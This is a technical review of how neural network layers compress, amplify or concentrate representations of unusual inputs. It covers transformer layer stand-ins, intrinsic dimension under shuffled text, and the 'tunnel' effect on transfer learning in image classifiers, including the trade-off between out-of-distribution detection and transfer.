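### A linear stand-in for a layer

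To find out which layers amplify unusual inputs, Sharma and colleagues fitted a matrix to each layer's behaviour. For many tokens, they recorded the vector $x_i$ that enters the layer and the vector $y_i$ that leaves it, and then found

$$W = \arg\min_W \sum_i \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2.$$

A layer that only copied its input would have $W = I$, so $W - I$ describes what the layer changes. The stable rank of $W - I$ measures how many directions the change is spread across. The gain, $\|Wx\|/\|x\|$, is the factor by which $W$ scales the length of $x$.

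The same weights can amplify one input much more than another. Suppose $W$ multiplies the first of two coordinates by 9 and leaves the second alone, so $W - I$ has stable rank 1. The vector (0.1, 1) becomes (0.9, 1), which is 1.3 times as long, while (1, 0.1) becomes (9, 0.1), which is 9.0 times as long.

Layer 3 of the fine-tuned Llama behaves much like this. Sharma and colleagues fitted separate matrices to MMLU questions about mathematics, which they treat here as nearly familiar, and to questions about religion, which they treat as distant.

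| Layer | Questions | Did TALE remove it? | Median gain | Spread of gains | Stable rank of $W-I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mathematics | No | 1.22 | 1.00–1.40 | 33.9 |
| 3 | Religion | No | 8.49 | 1 to over 600 | 1.02 |
| 8 | Mathematics | No | 0.99 | 0.93–1.06 | 105.6 |
| 21 | Mathematics | Yes | 1.08 | 1.00–1.14 | 125.9 |
| 25 | Religion | Yes | 1.09 | 0.95–1.30 | 1.11 |

TALE did not remove layer 3, so that layer's strong amplification, the most dramatic result in the study, has little to do with the improvement in accuracy. The removed layers in the table lengthen vectors by only 8% or 9%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small gains add up, which is reasonable, since five layers with a gain of 1.08 would lengthen a vector by 47%.

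A few extreme tokens could also distort the fit. Take one-number vectors, and suppose a layer leaves 100 tokens at 1 and turns one token from 2 into 1,000. The best-fitting multiplier is

$$w = \frac{100\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 1000}{100\cdot 1 + 4} = 20.2,$$

so the stand-in has a gain of 20.2 for every token, although the layer leaves almost all of them unchanged. Gains above 600 on the religion questions suggest that such tokens may be present. Massive activations would be an obvious candidate, but they usually occur at the first token of any text, so they don't readily explain why the mathematics questions look different.

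Questions about religion are probably not unusual for this model either, since it must have been trained on a lot of text about religion before its fine-tuning. Fitting the same matrices to the original Llama would help, because if layer 3 amplified religious text there too, the fine-tuning would not be the cause.

Sharma and colleagues also inserted the inverse of a stand-in for layer 23 after that layer, roughly cancelling it. Accuracy on high-school mathematics rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, compared with 37.8% when they removed the layer. Random rotations lowered accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers take these results as causal evidence that the distorted geometry lowers accuracy. But inserting an approximate inverse does almost the same thing as removing the layer, so it should give a similar result whatever the reason removal helps. The gain from removal is about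 five of the test's 270 questions.

### Concentration in the last layer

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked at how a single vector spreads its length over its coordinates. Their main measure is the share of the squared length held by the largest coordinates:

$$S_{\text{top-}k}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top }k\%} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

In Qwen2.5 models, this share rose in the final vector of the last token when mathematics problems were harder, questions had more wrong options, the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, or the text was longer. For longer texts, the share changed little in the middle layers and rose near the output.

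This concentration differs from fading or amplification, because doubling a vector leaves the share unchanged. It also differs from a fall in the dimension of a cloud of vectors. Ten vectors with one nonzero coordinate each are as concentrated as possible, but they span ten dimensions if those coordinates differ.

Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity, arguing that training gradually spreads out the vectors of inputs a model has mastered. To test this, they trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts. In their largest network after 1,500 steps, the top tenth of a vector's coordinates held 46.4% of its squared length for memorised facts, 46.7% for new facts that followed familiar patterns and 47.0% for unfamiliar ones. Smaller networks showed no clear trend. The figure for a vector of random Gaussian numbers would be about 44%, so even the vectors for unfamiliar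 facts were hardly sparse.

### Shuffled text

Shuffling makes a text unusual without changing its words. Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the words in each collection of texts, then compared the last tokens across texts again. The peak in intrinsic dimension they had found for ordinary text nearly vanished, and the dimension stayed low in every layer of all five models.

Viswanathan and colleagues found the reverse within single texts. When they cut each text into blocks and shuffled them, smaller blocks gave a higher peak in the dimension of the text's own tokens. Replacing words at random had a similar effect in Llama-3-8B. The average dimension was already higher when 10% of the words were replaced, and the rise usually levelled off at 40% to 60%.

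Both groups used the Gride estimator, and Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both results with Llama-3-8B, so the disagreement comes mainly from which points are included in the cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation of the results is inconsistent. They argue that tokens with related meanings have a lower dimension, which fits the rise within a text. But they attribute the fall across texts to the loss of shared meaning, which by the same argument should raise the dimension.

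A better explanation may be that the last token of an ordinary text carries a summary of the text's meaning, which varies in many ways from one text to another. The model can extract less meaning from shuffled text, so the last tokens of shuffled texts vary in fewer ways. Tokens within one text already share much of its meaning, so shuffling removes little variation among them. Shuffling also makes each next word harder to predict, and Viswanathan and colleagues found that texts with less predictable words tend to have a higher dimension (rank correlation of about 0.7 in OPT-6.7B).

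The choice of measure can also reverse the result. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated sentences from an artificial grammar and compared their last-token vectors in Pythia, Llama and Mistral models. Shuffling the words lowered the TwoNN estimate but raised the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance. Both measures describe the same vectors, so neither alone is enough to conclude that unusual text has fewer dimensions.

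Lee and colleagues propose that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects the variety of word sequences. In seven of nine models, linear dimension was strongly correlated with the size of the text after compression by gzip, a program that does not process meaning. In Pythia, the collapse in intrinsic dimension for shuffled text first appeared around training step 1,000, just before the models began to improve quickly at language tasks. This supports the idea that ordinary text has a higher intrinsic dimension because a trained model extracts something from word order.

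Malicious prompts are unusual in their purpose. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the dimension at each layer of Llama-3-8B, and it separated malicious prompts from harmless ones with 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets. In one dataset, the harmless texts came from a different source than the malicious ones, so the classifier may have detected differences in style. The result shows that the two kinds of prompt have different dimension profiles, but it does not show whether the model fades or amplifies malicious prompts.

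### Why the results could differ from those in image classifiers

Residual connections are the most obvious candidate. The layer that keeps only the first two of four numbers reduces the unusual input (0.2, 0.1, 3, 2) to 6% of its length. Adding a residual connection turns that input into (0.4, 0.2, 3, 2) instead, which preserves its length. But it also turns the ordinary input (3, 2, 0.1, 0.1) into (6, 4, 0.1, 0.1), which is twice as long as before, so the unusual input still shrinks relative to the ordinary one. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that the signal from unusual images shrinks even in a ResNet-20, which has residual connections.

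Normalisation makes the contrast between fading and amplification less sharp. If a layer turns (1, 0.1) into (9, 0.1) and the next step rescales the result to length 1, the second coordinate falls from about 0.1 to 0.011. Amplifying one direction then has the same effect as fading all the others. A low-rank amplifier could therefore make the details of an unusual prompt small relative to one dominant direction, even though it lengthens every vector before normalisation. Kang and colleagues also saw fading in image networks with batch or layer normalisation, so normalisation doesn't reliably prevent it.

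Whether a network fades or amplifies an unusual input depends at least as much on how the input is unusual as on the network's architecture. Noise and rotation damage the patterns an image classifier learned to detect, so its layers respond weakly. Larger coefficients in a regression prompt strengthen a pattern that the transformer already responds to. Image classifiers also amplify some unusual inputs, such as digits altered to fool them.

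The studies also differ in what they measured. Kang and colleagues measured the output of a weight matrix, while Sharma and colleagues measured distances in the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Suppose the sum is 10 for both a familiar and an unusual input, and a layer adds −4 for the familiar input and 1 for the unusual one. The layer's output is four times weaker for the unusual input, but the sums become 6 and 11. The layer would therefore fade the unusual input by the first measure and amplify it by the second. Kang and colleagues found that a small language model's predictions drift towards a constant on unusual reviews, but they measured the strength of the internal signal only in image networks. Taking both measurements in one transformer, on the same prompts, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

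## Whether reduced dimension harms performance on new tasks

People often adapt a trained network to a new task by keeping its features and training only a new classifier on top. This works if the features still separate the new classes. Masarczyk and colleagues argue that the late layers of image classifiers compress features in a way that makes them less useful for new classes, so features from the middle of the network are often better. Larger studies have since found the same problem in many small classifiers, but much less of it in models trained on large and varied image collections.

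### The extractor and the tunnel

Masarczyk and colleagues divide a network into two parts. The first layers, which they call the extractor, make the training classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the features and add little accuracy. The tunnel starts at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. The table also gives the starting layer for a 98% threshold.

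| Network | Training images | Start at the 95% mark | Start at the 98% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

On CIFAR-10, the tunnel makes up nearly two-thirds of VGG-19 under either threshold. Its boundary is much less sharp in ResNet-34, where raising the threshold by three points moves the boundary from layer 20 to layer 29.

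Through the tunnel of the VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the numerical rank of the features falls to about the number of classes. Features of images in the same class move closer together, and the class centres move apart. Over the same layers, probes trained on ten classes from CIFAR-100 become less accurate.

A probe can separate many classes even when the features have low rank, so performance on a new task depends on which differences between inputs the features preserve. CIFAR-10 has a class for cats but none for leopards or tigers, so training on it does little to make a network distinguish spots from stripes. If the tunnel removes that difference, no probe on the later layers can recover it.

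In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there. This compression starts earlier than neural collapse, which develops late in training. The tunnel's weights changed much less than the extractor's, but resetting the tunnel to its initial weights still made the network far less accurate.

Fully connected networks of different depths all had tunnels that began at the fourth layer, so extra layers only lengthened the tunnel. Width had a smaller effect. In a VGG-19 with a quarter of the usual channels, the tunnel began at layer 8 instead of 7. Doubling the channels made no difference, and ResNet-34 showed no clear trend. Training on more classes tends to delay the tunnel, as the two rows for ResNet-34 show, but going from 30 to all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 moved the start of the tunnel by only one layer in both VGG-19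 and ResNet-34.

### A reply from 64 networks

All of these experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the tunnel also appears under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, 52 on 100 ImageNet classes at resolutions from 32 to 224 pixels and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then trained 8,604 linear probes, using each network's training classes and eight other image datasets.

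Their definition of the tunnel depends on the new classes instead of the old ones. If $a_m$ is the best accuracy that a probe reaches on a new collection at any layer, and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the last layer before the classifier, the share of performance retained is

$$r = 100\times\frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

A network that reaches 60% accuracy at its best layer and 45% at its last feature layer retains 75%, because 45 is 75% of 60. This measure doesn't reflect how good the features are overall, so a network stuck at 20% in every layer would retain 100%. Using accuracy on new classes instead of the training classes matters because the two can change at different layers. In one VGG trained on 32-pixel images, accuracy on the training classes reached the 95% mark only at layer 14, but accuracy on new classes had been falling since layer 9.

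Averaged over the eight collections, 39 networks had a strong tunnel (less than 80% retained), 13 a medium one (80% to 90%), 8 a weak one (90% to 95%) and 4 a negligible one. So the tunnel isn't universal, though three in five networks had a strong one. The counts depend on which networks the researchers chose to train. Half were trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), an unusual choice in practice.

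The paired comparisons are more informative, because they change one factor at a time:

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Removing the first two pooling steps, for 32-pixel images | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Using a VGG with 17 layers instead of 11 | 89.2% | 69.4% |

Masarczyk and colleagues also found that extra depth harms performance on new tasks. The pooling result suggests that some tunnels form because the network shrinks an already tiny image too soon.

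Harun and colleagues also varied the number of classes and the number of images separately. When they divided 10,000 training images among 10, 50 or 100 classes, using more classes greatly weakened the tunnel. When they kept 100 classes and raised the number of images per class from 100 to 700, the tunnel changed little. This fits the idea that a classifier discards differences between inputs that it doesn't need to tell its own classes apart.

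They consider higher resolution one of the main remedies, but in their tests it had only a small effect on the share retained. Going from 32 to 64 pixels made no significant difference. Going from 32 to 224 pixels had an effect size of 0.198, so a random 224-pixel result beats a random 32-pixel one about 60% of the time. Resolution had a large effect only on another measure, which rewards high accuracy on both old and new classes.

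Under the revised hypothesis, the extractor grows as the training images become more diverse, and with enough diversity there is no tunnel. The share retained does not measure dimension, so these experiments show when late layers become worse for new classes, but not whether a fall in dimension is the reason.

Klindt (2026) points out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read almost anything from a layer with enough varied features, even random ones. Early layers might therefore do well in any such comparison simply because they output more numbers. This can't explain the drop in the VGGs of Harun and colleagues. They averaged each channel over the whole image before training a probe, and later VGG layers have at least as many channels as earlier ones, so the early layers gave the probe no more numbers than the later ones.

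### Large pretrained models

Harun and colleagues also tested eight public models trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak tunnels.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) examines current transformers in more detail, using more than 144,000 probes, about 90,000 of them on 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. The study compares the last layer's output with the outputs of all the other layers and with the intermediate steps inside each layer. In the four models with 307 million parameters, average accuracy at the last layer's output was 94% to 98% of that at the best location. On the scale of Harun and colleagues, that is a weak or negligible tunnel.

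The loss was much larger on some unfamiliar material. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, choosing the best location raised the accuracy of the model DINOv2 from 4.8% to 10.2%. Across the 18 datasets, the gain tended to be larger on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that already classifies 99.6% of flower photographs correctly can improve by at most 0.4 percentage points.

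Most of the best locations were outside the middle of the network. In 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the best features were the activations inside a feedforward block, most often in the last layer. The last layer computes these activations from the running sum near the end of the network, so the information was still present there and had only become harder for a linear probe to read. These activations also have more units than the layer's output, which gives a probe more features to use. The gains therefore exaggerate how much the late layers discard.

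In language models, Odonnat and colleagues found that a good fixed location was at 60% depth, in the normalised vectors that enter the feedforward block. It recovered 86% of the gain from the best location. The last layers of these models must predict the next token, so they may well be less suited to classifying whole texts.

Middle layers can also help when the classes stay the same and only the images change. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that the layer just before the last feature layer gave higher accuracy than the last one on every dataset tested, although the best layer depended on how the images changed.

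### Swapping tunnels between tasks

Training one network on two tasks in a row also tests whether a tunnel hurts new tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each stage. Harun and colleagues did the same with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy on the first task. The ResNet results are for 224-pixel images.

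| Layers used | VGG-19, 5 classes per task | ResNet-18, 50 classes per task |
|---|---|---|
| First extractor, first tunnel | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| First extractor, second tunnel | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| Second extractor, first tunnel, after retraining | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Second extractor alone, after retraining | 74.4% | 52.5% |

In the VGG-19, the two tunnels were interchangeable, and leaving the tunnel out made it much easier to recover performance on the first task. In the ResNet-18, swapping tunnels lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, and leaving the tunnel out made recovery slightly worse.

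The number of classes may explain the difference. A tunnel that gathers features into five clusters can probably work for any five classes that the extractor has already separated. With 50 classes per task, the last three layers of the ResNet-18 count as a tunnel by the 95% rule but still do task-specific work, so calling them a tunnel is rather misleading.

### Predicting transfer from familiar images

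If compression harms transfer, poor transfer should be predictable without seeing the new task. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random starting weights within each kind. Training accuracy was always above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They measured the last features on CIFAR-10 images only, then trained probes on classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

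Two of their measures come from asking how far one can reduce the features before the classes mix. Suppose one projects the features onto a random subspace. Let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half of the time. For $P$ classes,

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

Here $D$ is the effective dimension of the classes, with most weight on the points that matter for separating them, and $R$ is the spread within a class relative to its distance from the origin. The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1, and is low when a network has compressed its classes more than separating them requires. With two classes, $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, lowering $D$ from 10 to 8 lowers $N_{\text{crit}}$ from 11.1 to 8.9, so a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate.

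Networks with lower $D$ and $\Psi$ on CIFAR-10 did worse on new classes, across architectures, optimisers and both sets of new classes. The participation ratio within classes also predicted performance on new classes well, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted it weakly. Numerical rank was usually predictive but failed in a few cases, such as VGG-19 with one of the optimisers.

High dimension alone isn't enough for good transfer, since untrained networks have very high-dimensional features and transfer badly. The pattern is also specific to new classes. When Chou and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 classes and corrupted the images with noise or blur-like changes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance.

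The method was then applied to 20 public ImageNet architectures, each with older and newer weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy, but they often transfer worse. For one network, RegNet-X 16GF, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.1% to 82.7%, while accuracy at classifying aircraft types fell from 41.8% to 28.0%. The effective dimension $D$ fell from 10.5 to 8.8.

Chou and colleagues predicted that the weights with clearly higher $D$ and $\Psi$ would transfer better. They could apply this rule to 14 of the 20 architectures, and it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) across nine new datasets. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time across all 20 architectures.

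That contrast overstates how well the prediction works. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. The two rules give different answers for only one architecture, a Wide ResNet-50, where the newer weights had the higher dimension and transferred better on eight of nine datasets. For the three vision transformers, the prediction was right in 12 of 27 comparisons. Other measures and pairs of measures, including neural collapse and numerical rank, scored between 62% and 76%, so the test doesn't show that one measure of dimension is better than another.

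The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore better evidence for the link than the public models. But they don't establish that low dimension causes the failures, because learning rate and weight decay can also affect transfer in other ways. Chou and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. They cite a 2022 study by Galanti, György and Hutter, which found that neural collapse can carry over to new classes if the network is trained on enough classes with many images each.

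### Detection against transfer

Compression can make images of new classes easier to detect but harder to learn from. Suppose a network places familiar cats at (1, 0), familiar dogs at (−1, 0), and all birds and fish, which it has never seen, at (0, 1). A detector can flag every bird and fish as new, but no probe can tell the birds from the fish. Both tasks would be easy in the same two dimensions if the birds were at (0, 1) and the fish at (0, −1).

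In trained networks, detecting unusual images conflicts with transferring to new tasks, though not strictly. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a 17-layer VGG trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse tended to be better at detecting unusual images (correlation 0.77) and worse for transfer (−0.60).

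They then built networks that use different layers for the two tasks. The main part of the network, the encoder, supplies features for new tasks. Training discourages it from collapsing by adding the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\ne n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\|\Big),$$

where $\bar z_n$ is the feature vector of image $n$ scaled to length 1. Halving every nearest-neighbour distance raises this penalty by 0.69, and it grows without limit as neighbours merge. After the encoder come two layers with fixed weights, the projector, which encourage collapse and supply the features for detection and for the original classes.

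The table compares the result with a standard VGG. Detection error is the share of unusual images that pass as ordinary when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images. Lower spread within classes means stronger collapse.

| Features | Spread within classes | Error on the training classes | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG | 0.77 | 12.2% | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| New network, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% | 87.6% |
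| New network, projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The new network does better than the ordinary one at both tasks and is almost as accurate on its training classes. But the ordinary network was easy to beat at detection, because its 95% error is what random guessing would give. Even the projector misses about two-thirds of the unusual images.

The table also shows that collapse alone doesn't determine how well a network detects unusual images. The encoder is less collapsed than the ordinary network, yet detects them somewhat better. In a small vision transformer, the method lowered detection error from 90.2% to 83.2%, although the projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network. Transfer error barely changed (52.6% compared with 52.7%).

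### Experiments that change the compression

Comparing layers can't show that a fall in dimension causes worse performance on new tasks, because many other things change with depth. A better test is to vary how strongly a network compresses its features while keeping its accuracy on the original task about the same.

The closest experiment of this kind is in *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), by Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues. A classifier usually turns its class scores $e_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

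$$p_i = \frac{\exp(e_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k/T)}.$$

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the first class a probability of 88%, while a temperature of 10 gives it only 55%. A network trained at the higher temperature needs scores ten times as large to be equally confident. It can produce them by aligning the strongest directions of successive layers, so that their effects multiply and a few directions dominate the features.

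Except on ImageNet, the researchers changed only one training setting, the temperature. The table shows the results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on house numbers. The last column gives the drop in accuracy from the best layer to the last, as a share of the best layer's accuracy.

| Network | Temperature | Layers needed for 99% of final accuracy | Rank of the class scores | Accuracy lost on house numbers |
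|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 1 | 100% | 99 | 12% |
| ResNet-34 | 10 | 91% | 99 | 37% |
| ResNet-34 | 100 | 72% | 90 | 49% |
| ResNet-34 | 200 | 72% | 61 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | 1 | 53% | 74 | 69% |
| VGG-19 | 10 | 53% | 55 | 62% |
| VGG-19 | 50 | 53% | 46 | 68% |
| VGG-19 | 100 | 53% | 45 | 69% |

The change in temperature caused the worse transfer in ResNet-34. In a separate test, it also improved detection, with the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 rising from 0.62 to 0.76. A single training setting can therefore move a network along the trade-off between transfer and detection.

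However, the rank of the class scores doesn't explain the loss of transfer. In ResNet-34, the loss tripled before the rank changed, and hardly grew when the rank dropped from 90 to 61. In VGG-19, the rank fell by more than a third while the loss stayed about the same. The loss follows the length of the tunnel much more closely. The rank of the hidden features could still contribute, since the class scores can span at most about 100 directions no matter how the hidden layers change.

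Harun, Gallardo and Kanan changed the spread of the features more directly, by training two VGGs that differed only in whether the encoder was penalised for placing features close together. The penalty raised the rank of the encoder's features and improved transfer, detection and accuracy on the training classes. This is the most direct support for the claim that less compressed features transfer better, although the penalty also changes how the features are arranged.

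The larger gain came from changing the normalisation layers. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately lowered transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%, while error on the training classes stayed near 12.5%. Collapse in the encoder also weakened. But batch normalisation rescales new images using statistics from the training images, which could harm transfer even if the dimension stayed the same. With batch normalisation, the full method had a higher transfer error than the ordinary VGG.

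None of these experiments changes only the rank. An experiment could do this by taking the features just before a tunnel, removing directions until their rank matches the rank at the end of the tunnel, and training new probes. If the original classes remained separable and accuracy on new classes fell as much as it does through the tunnel, the lower rank would be enough to explain the drop in accuracy.
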